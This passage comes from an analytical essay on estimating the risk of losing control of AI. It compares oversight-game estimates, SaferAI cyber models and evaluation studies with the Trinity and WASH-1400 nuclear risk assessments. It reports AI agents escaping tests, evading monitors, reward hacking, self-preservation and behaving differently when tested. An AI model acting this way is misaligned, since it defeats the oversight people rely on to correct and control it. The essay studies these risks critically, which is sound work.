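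Whether a loss of control is permanent matters just as much. If people regain control after nine failures in ten, a 10% chance of failure becomes a 1% chance of permanent loss, and the half-life rises from 6.6 intervals to 69. At that recovery rate, even a 90% chance of failure would give a half-life of more than seven intervals. OpenAI's agent got out of its test, but the loss of control was evidently not permanent, since the company was later able to tell the public about it.

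The Compton constant concerns superintelligent systems, which could anticipate attempts to shut them down, so recovery might be much harder. The assumption that loss of control is permanent may be right for such systems, but it is a separate claim, and a model playing Mafia or checking a program for hidden faults provides no evidence for it.

### The calculation before the first bomb test

The history behind the name "Compton constant" is more complicated than the story the name suggests, in which physicists calculated the probability of destroying the world and decided that it was low enough.

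In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to fuse more, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to Compton, his superior. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theory division, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. Bethe told this story in 1991 to the science journalist John Horgan, who published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

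The calculation people usually cite is in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe the method in some detail in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A fire spreads only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it. At each temperature, the three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away, mostly as X-rays that pass straight through air. They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor", and the reaction dies out if this is above 1.

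Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists based their estimate on the size of the nuclei, which gives a very high rate of fusion. They also assumed at first that the energy released would stay in place and keep the air hot. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

Even with these assumptions, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at tens of billions of degrees, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). The physicists found 1.6 a bit low for comfort, but no weapon they had in mind could have reached such a temperature.

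Later work supported them. Wiescher and Langanke recount that experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rates in the early 1950s and found them lower than the report had assumed. Wellerstein mentions two recalculations, one in 1951 and one in the 1970s. The second found that even the oceans could burn only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off an absurdly large bomb.

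The 1946 report left out the radioactive carbon that forms when neutrons from nuclear explosions hit nitrogen. By the 1960s, bomb tests had roughly doubled the concentration of this carbon in the atmosphere. The omission didn't affect whether the air would ignite, so the model was still adequate for the question it was built to answer.

The report gives no probability of catastrophe. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it admits a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way than the physicists had modelled, and recommends further work. In other words, the physicists were fairly sure of the answer their model gave but less sure that they had the right model, and they did not try to quantify that doubt.

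### Where Compton's number came from

The number appeared in print in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), reports her account that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, but the calculations put it slightly lower. Three in a million was thus the limit on acceptable risk rather than the estimated risk.

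Later accounts give different figures. Horgan and The Guardian give "slightly less" than one in three million, and dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, repeated it after the Guardian article. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. Somebody probably turned "three in a million" into the similar-sounding "one in three million", which is nine times smaller, and the exponent in Engels and colleagues' paper looks like a slip.

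None of the three seems to come from a calculation. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and he found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive one. When he contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought the figure far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

Compton may not have said it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent leans toward believing that Compton did say it, because he apparently never corrected an account that made him look reckless.

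Bethe himself thought ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. That may slightly overstate what people knew in 1945. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later grew tired of the subject and played down the earlier concern.

The Trinity calculation is a good precedent for calculating a risk carefully, but not for reducing the result to a percentage. The physicists worked from well-understood laws of radiation and chose main assumptions that leaned towards overstating the danger, so if an input was wrong, the real risk was probably lower than they had calculated. Their conclusion could hold despite many mistakes, but not if they had missed a way for the atmosphere to burn.

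Errors in the oversight games could make the 90% estimate too low or too high. Models that only act out deception may be easier to catch than models that intend to deceive, which would make the real risk higher. The games also assume that the AI tries to escape, which makes the estimate too high, and the Narrator's bias toward a good story might raise it further. Without knowing the sizes of these errors, nobody can treat the 90% as an upper or lower limit on the risk.

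### The case for asking for a figure anyway

Tegmark's demand that companies calculate the risk is easier to defend than his 90% estimate. A company that says it feels good about its safety measures gives outsiders nothing to check. Engels and colleagues published their win rates, slopes and formulas, so a critic can change one assumption and see the answer move from 9% to 58%. They also note that expert estimates of the chance of losing control range from negligible to very high. A formula would at least help the experts identify which assumption they disagree about.

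Kent describes a case in which explicit figures did this. Around 2000, two groups of physicists considered whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. Both groups had theoretical reasons to think it would not, which physicists generally found convincing. But the groups also used astronomical evidence, such as the survival of the Moon, to put upper limits on the risk, and at first suggested that these limits were reassuring enough by themselves.

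One group's main upper limit on the risk was two in 100 million over the life of the experiment. Because the group had given a number instead of only saying it was confident, Kent could multiply that number by the world's population to get an expected toll of up to 120 deaths, not counting future generations. The other group had written that a limit of roughly one in 10,000 still left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew that description and stopped claiming to know what level of risk was acceptable.

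Kent also thought the American government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version. Publishing a number had made the mistake easy to find, but he knew of no effort to seek authorisation again after the revision.

His remedy was to have people agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in it. According to the Guardian, Tegmark proposed that the companies calculate the risks of their own products. They have the best access to the systems and the oversight methods they use, so they probably have to do much of the calculation. They also have an obvious interest in the result, and the table above shows how much freedom they would have to choose a convenient one.

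If companies all used the same four games and fitted the same straight lines, they would get similar figures even if the real relationship stopped being linear just beyond the tested range, so their agreement would not show that the lines hold there. Differences might be more useful to a regulator, as long as each company published its assumptions. If one company reported a 5% chance of failure and another 60%, the regulator could ask whether they disagreed about the gap in ability, the independence of the steps or the chance of recovering from a failure, and then ask for evidence on that point.

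## What AI rules ask for, and what other evidence exists

A regulator can question a company's risk estimate only if the company has produced one. The European Union comes closest to requiring such estimates. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Companies that choose to sign the Code commit to keeping the systemic (large-scale) risks from their models at an acceptable level.

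Loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that signatories to the Code have to assess. The others are cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, a company first works out how a model could lead to harm (risk modelling) and then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be (risk estimation). The estimate can be a percentage or a rating in words, such as "moderate", so a company can follow the Code without putting a number on the chance of losing control.

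The Code often requires methods that are at least "the state of the art". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define this term and that experts do not agree on what it means for AI risk. This undefined term may be the easiest way for a simulated figure to enter European policy. If regulators came to see oversight games as the state of the art, companies would have a strong reason to run them, even if nobody had checked that the games were adequate for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

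These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. As the National Law Review explains, it did not postpone the systemic-risk duties for the largest models.

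In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both numbers concern the size of the harm, not how probable it has to be. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents. The incident reports may eventually improve risk estimates more than the frameworks do, because modellers could count the incidents.

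The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda by an international group of AI scientists, is closer to what Tegmark wants. It recommends quantifying the probability that a strategy for controlling AI will succeed, but it sets priorities for researchers and places no duty on companies.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

The main alternative to a single game comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack, such as phishing by amateurs and ransomware attacks on small businesses.

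Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 gangs each try 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI brings in 20 more gangs, lets each try 25 attacks and raises the success rate to 7%, the loss more than doubles to $42 million, although no factor has risen by more than 40%.

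The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack in the researchers' example gives 560 possibilities, most of which they rule out as rare, unrealistic or less informative.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who do not use AI, based on incident reports and past cases.
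4. Pick tests of AI ability to serve as indicators. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible annual losses.

In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and can revise them.

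For the last step, a computer turns each answer into a probability distribution. It uses beta distributions for probabilities, because these always stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, it uses a related curve called a PERT distribution. If this runs from *a* to *b* and its most likely value is *m*, its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose damage per attack could be anywhere from $50,000 to $400,000 and is most likely to be $100,000. The mean is about $142,000, well over the most likely value, because the range extends much further above $100,000 than below it.

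A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies the values to get an annual loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the losses shows how uncertain the experts are about the total. All the values in a run come from the same expert, so one expert's high estimate of how much AI helps attackers at one step is not combined with another's low estimate at the next.

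This preserves some of the links between factors, but not all. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, depending on how good AI turns out to be at hacking. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, gives 25%. But if AI is either good at both steps or bad at both, the overall chance is either 64% or 4%, which averages 34%. Models that treat factors as independent can therefore underestimate the risk. Accounting for the links is laborious because, as Jackson and colleagues note, five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45.

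### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, expected loss was higher with AI at the level available in October 2025 than without AI. The losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both tests.

In almost all of the models, the range of possible losses also widened as the assumed AI became more capable. This is reasonable, since the experts were asked about attacks with tools that nobody had seen yet. The estimates from the oversight games, by contrast, have no margin of error at any gap in ability.

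These ranges show how unsure the estimators were, but the estimates could be wrong by more than the ranges suggest. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one ransomware scenario. For the other eight of the nine models, the estimates came from language models playing the roles of experts. On the scenario that both groups covered, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times larger. The language models' estimates also did not become more uncertain as the assumed AI improved.

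Differences in the shape of the estimated ranges may also have distorted the results. In two models, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the no-AI estimates. In the example above, suppose an estimator raises the most likely damage from $100,000 to $110,000 but narrows the range to between $80,000 and $140,000. The mean falls from $142,000 to $110,000, even though the estimator thinks AI makes the typical attack worse.

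Murray and colleagues found this problem because they published the parts of their estimates as well as the totals. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The models leave out how defenders might respond, which probably makes the estimated losses too high. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and handle rare, enormous losses poorly, which probably makes the estimates too low.

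### Why quantify at all

The SaferAI researchers have several reasons for publishing numbers they don't fully trust. With numbers, people can compare AI risks with better-understood ones and judge whether a safeguard reduces a risk enough. Regulators can define limits by the amount of harm, whereas companies' current safety frameworks mostly define them by what a model can do. Numbers also make it easier to see where experts disagree, since two people who both expect AI to increase cybercrime "significantly" may have very different increases in mind.

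I find their last reason the most convincing for cyber attacks: a number can turn out to be wrong.

 

If a model predicts that AI will multiply ransomware losses by ten and recorded losses stay flat, the researchers know that the model needs fixing. They can make this comparison because existing records of cybercrime losses provide a baseline. SaferAI hopes to extend the method to loss of control, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that this risk has no such baseline.

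Insurers have some experience estimating losses from events without precedent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which the US Treasury invents a terrorist attack and requires most of the relevant insurers to estimate its cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and Carpenter and colleagues want a version for AI disasters.

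The insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, without having to estimate how likely it is. A government can use this conditional projection to plan its reserves or emergency response, but it would not show a regulator whether a model is safe enough to release. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make its losses much harder to estimate than those of one plane crash.

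### Validation without the event

Jackson and colleagues based their September 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of them work at SaferAI, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of SaferAI's method, but they discuss the problems frankly.

The biggest problem is validation. Modellers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe, and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose of helping people avoid one. The workshop did not resolve this. One partial solution is to test pieces of a model. For example, researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, compare their results with those of novices without it, and see whether the difference matches the model's assumption. Another is to vary each input and see how much the result changes.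 This shows which errors would matter most, but not whether the model is realistic.

Another problem is that researchers can model only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so the total from their scenarios may be only a lower bound on the risk. This matters when regulators set thresholds. Suppose the limit is $1 billion in expected annual damage. If the modelled scenarios add up to $1.3 billion, the company is over the limit, provided the individual estimates are not too high. If they add up to $600 million, the regulator has learned little about whether the company complies, because the missing scenarios could account for another $400 million or more.

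The figures from the oversight games are not even lower bounds, since their errors could go either way.

Jackson and colleagues conclude, as Parker does, that the quality of a model depends on its use. A low estimate may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to fund first, while enforcing a limit may require an upper bound. They also recommend building several models with different structures. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, which would help a government choose between the safeguards. The shared ranking would be less reassuring if both models left out the same factor, which is quite possible when a small group of researchers builds most of the models.

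### How good the evidence for loss of control is

Researchers can grade the experiments that bear on the risk instead of estimating it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for 19 recent studies, looking for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception.

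Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, for example whether an apparent lie is deception rather than a phrase the model has memorised. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test.

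A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three counted as speculative. Any other study counted as weak or strong evidence for or against the property, depending on its ratings and findings. The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

The researchers rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They classed autonomous replication as speculative because the two studies of it had opposite results. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". No study had high external validity. Their overall rating for loss of control was "weakly plausible".

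The verdict "weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. A blurred X-ray may be weak evidence of a broken bone, but that doesn't mean the bone is probably intact. Likewise, the verdict is compatible with a 1% or a 50% chance of losing control, so nobody can put it into the formula for the control half-life.

Better experiments might not fix this entirely. The most realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore think there may be a limit to how good the evidence on the most dangerous properties can get. If so, a regulator who demands the same standard of proof for every risk will tend to neglect the risks that are hardest to test safely.

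The systems in the 19 studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. The verdict is more credible because it is cautious despite this selection, and despite three of the researchers, including Uuk, being affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned about this risk for years.

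### A score for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., November 2026) tried to combine such properties into one number. The researchers reasoned that for developers to lose control of an AI system, the system would need to have goals they do not share, be capable of acting on them, and get past monitoring. They measured these three factors with 29 sets of tasks, scored each from 0 to 1, and multiplied the scores. A model that scored 0.4 for misaligned motives, 0.7 for harmful capabilities and 0.4 for evading monitors would get about 0.11 overall. The models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

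The researchers then checked the score against a separate test, which Engels and colleagues have not yet done with their success rates. They wrote 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios, making 400 test cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal in a contained simulation. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the harmful goal and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, did not detect this.

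Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. Because there are so few models, the 95% interval from a standard formula is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the formula assumes the models are unrelated, and five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios.

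This is decent evidence that the score can help identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. It is much weaker evidence about real loss of control, because the failures were simulated too. Each scenario also combined one motive, one capability and one way of evading monitors from the list the researchers used to build the score, so the test could not reveal a danger missing from that list.

The score is not a probability either. One Qwen model failed in 32% of the test cases, although no model's score was above 0.17. Two measures can correlate strongly even when their values are quite different, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A stronger monitor would presumably have lowered the failure rates without changing the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that regulators could tie control requirements to risks measured in this way, but no one knows how much harm a limit of, say,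 0.15 would correspond to.

The score looks more useful for comparing safeguards. Training the Qwen model against its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect brought it down to 22%. A developer could use results like these to choose between two kinds of training, if the ranking held outside the simulation.

All these kinds of tests become less informative when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

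### Expert judgement

The most publicized figures did not come from any of these methods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this with estimates from other prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction.

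Hubinger's figure reached politicians within days. According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Darren Jones, a British politician, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. A single sentence from a well-placed expert seems to have been at least as persuasive as the table of results and several formulas that Tegmark got from the oversight games.

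A Lawfare article argues that policymakers should not ignore a rough expert estimate of 10% just because nobody can calculate the risk precisely. That seems right for deciding whether to take the risk seriously, since even a 2% risk would justify a lot of research and probably a treaty negotiation. Hubinger's estimate is much less useful for choosing what the treaty should say, because it does not show which step towards disaster he considers most likely or how much any safeguard would help. Axios notes that 10% can also be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and some readers suspected marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

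The figure also concerns future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence that AI might help build. A regulator deciding whether to allow a current model's release would need an estimate for that model.

Anthropic has made a judgement of this narrower kind, that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the rating that October and tentatively agreed, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

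"Low" is vaguer than "over 10%", but METR's reason makes the rating easier to use. A regulator who accepts the rating knows that it could stop applying as soon as a much more capable model appears, even if nothing has gone wrong.

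## The 1975 reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers once had to estimate the probability of an accident that had not yet happened in a commercial reactor. By 1975, about 50 large reactors were producing electricity in the United States. Together they had run for about 200 reactor-years (the number of reactors multiplied by the average years each had run), and none had melted its fuel. That record was too short to be very reassuring. Even if reactors melted down once every 200 reactor-years on average, a rate nobody would have accepted, there would have been a 37% chance of seeing no meltdown by then.

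Earlier attempts to estimate reactor risk had gone badly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 government study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, polled experts and settled on a probability of around one in a million a year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a later attempt in which a contractor's estimates ran from one in 100 million a year down to one in 10 quadrillion. The commission considered these absurdly optimistic and shelved the work. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study.

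This became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. The Commission (NRC) took over as regulator while the work was under way. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. He had warned at the outset that the results might be quite inaccurate because there was so little data.

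### Event trees and fault trees

There were no records of commercial meltdowns, so Rasmussen's team broke a meltdown down into smaller failures that were well recorded, such as pumps that did not start and valves that stuck.

An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks in one reactor in 1,000 each year. Emergency cooling should then stop the fuel from melting, but it fails one time in 100. If the fuel melts, water sprays should wash radioactive material out of the air inside the building, and they also fail one time in 100. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it.

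| After the pipe breaks | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | No meltdown | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, sprays work | Meltdown, small release | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Cooling fails, sprays fail | Meltdown, large release | 1 in 10 million |

An analyst would get the "one time in 100" for the cooling from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 20. Both have to fail, so the analyst multiplies the two chances and gets one in 400. All the water also passes through a single valve, which sticks shut three times in 400. Either problem would stop the cooling, so the analyst adds their chances (ignoring the tiny overlap) and gets four in 400, or one in 100.

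The team traced thousands of such paths at two real reactors. It took failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries, and used engineers' judgement where there were no records. To estimate deaths and damage, it analysed 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

### When failures share a cause

Multiplying along a path is correct only if each probability accounts for what has already failed. Suppose the emergency cooling and the sprays share a power supply. Each still fails one time in 100, but in a tenth of those cases the cause is a power cut that stops both. The chance that both fail after a pipe break is then about one in 930 instead of one in 10,000. A large release becomes almost 11 times as likely, at about one in 930,000 a year. An analyst could not detect this from separate failure records for the cooling and the sprays, because neither system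 fails more often than before.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. Bartel's example is two pumps that break down because someone maintained both incorrectly. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several systems that were supposed to back each other up, partly because cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. At the worst point, the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump intended for another purpose.

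### One in 20,000

The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a margin of a factor of five either way (one in 100,000 to one in 4,000). With the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, the central estimate meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. The most likely meltdown would cause less than one death and less than $1 million in damage outside the plant, because the containment building would hold most of the radioactive material long enough for it to settle or wash out of the air.

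Meltdowns were therefore more likely than many people had thought, but most would do less harm. Far more people read the executive summary than the rest of the study, and the summary emphasised how small the risk was compared with everyday dangers.

| Cause of death | Average person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 1 in 25,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
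| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The summary also put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite strike.

This comparison was misleading in two ways. The figures for cars and lightning came from counting deaths, while the reactor figure came from a long chain of calculations and judgements. The reactor figure also left out people who would die of cancer years later. Further on, the summary estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, which could add up to several thousand over a few decades.

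### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

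One of the reviewers' examples concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, so if the failures were independent, the chance would be one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected all three rods, the chance would be one in a million. The team multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. There was no good reason to prefer either method, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

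They also objected to the team's analysis of Browns Ferry. The last four working relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough to pump in water, failed after five and a half hours. To estimate the chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the fuel was giving off more heat, the team assumed that they failed at random, with an average lifetime equal to the one lifetime observed. Under that assumption, the chance of an earlier failure is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, however long the valves actually lasted.

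In fact, the valves stopped because their shared air tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, the team gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a later report by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so even people who considered the study too pessimistic agreed that it was overconfident.

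The reviewers nevertheless thought event trees and fault trees were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, especially where good data existed. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a meltdown rate far below what experience had already shown.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The commission had called the study "soundly based and impressive" in 1975, but it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Staff could still use the study's method to rank possible accidents and compare designs.

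### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped and their backups delivered no water. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

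Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident. It had found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed a lot to the overall risk, and that large pipe breaks contributed less than people had thought. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. The study's most useful result had been available for more than three years, but its headline figure had attracted much more attention.

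The Three Mile Island accident also fitted the Reactor Safety Study's prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The study predicted that a fully molten core would eventually melt through the concrete floor, but only part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, and the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor's steel vessel.

The reviewers had suspected that the study underrated how much people would help during an accident. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators made the accident worse by shutting down pumps that were still circulating water through the core.

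One accident was only weak evidence about the meltdown rate. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2.5%, and at the top of the study's range it was about 12%. The estimate was therefore probably too low, though the accident may have been bad luck. If the true rate had been 12 times lower than the estimate, as Science Applications' argument might suggest, the chance would have been about 0.2%.

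### What regulators kept

Regulators could still use the study to rank weak points, because errors that affected every accident path about equally would not change the order. For instance, it found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way, contributed most to meltdown risk in one of the two reactors. By the time of the Lewis review, the reactors with this problem already had a remedy. The study also drew attention to the danger of losing all electrical power, though Bartel recounts that the NRC did not issue a rule on this until 1988.

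Omissions were a bigger problem for the ranking. The study treated fires and earthquakes as minor contributors, but the reviewers were not convinced. Researchers later built separate models for both. When the NRC published a new study of five plants in 1990, it listed several kinds of failure that engineers had been less aware of in 1975, including leaking pump seals and hidden links between systems. It advised caution about any estimated core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because of what the models might still omit.

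Robert Budnitz, a Lewis reviewer and former critic of the study, judged it more favorably 40 years later. He thought it had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right", though the NRC's 1990 list suggests that the study's coverage was less complete than he implied.

The NRC set numerical safety goals in 1986, when it decided that a nuclear plant should raise nearby residents' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer by no more than 0.1% each. The executive summary had put the average American's risk of accidental death at one in 1,600 a year, so on that basis the first goal would limit the added risk to about one in 1.6 million a year. The NRC later added a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, which Engels and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. The NRC uses this target to help judge rules and proposed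 changes, and a plant does not automatically have to close if its calculated risk is higher.

By 1986 American reactors had run for around 1,000 reactor-years, far too few to test the benchmark directly. To show by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that core damage is rarer than one in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors would have to run for about 300 years (30,000 reactor-years) without any. But engineers had learned a lot about parts. If 100 reactors have 50 pumps each, and each pump fails once a century on average, engineers have about 50 failures to study every year.

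### The estimate against later experience

Light-water reactors, the type the study covered, have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide and have had two accidents in which cores melted, at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. (Chernobyl was a different type of reactor.) At the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be a little under one.

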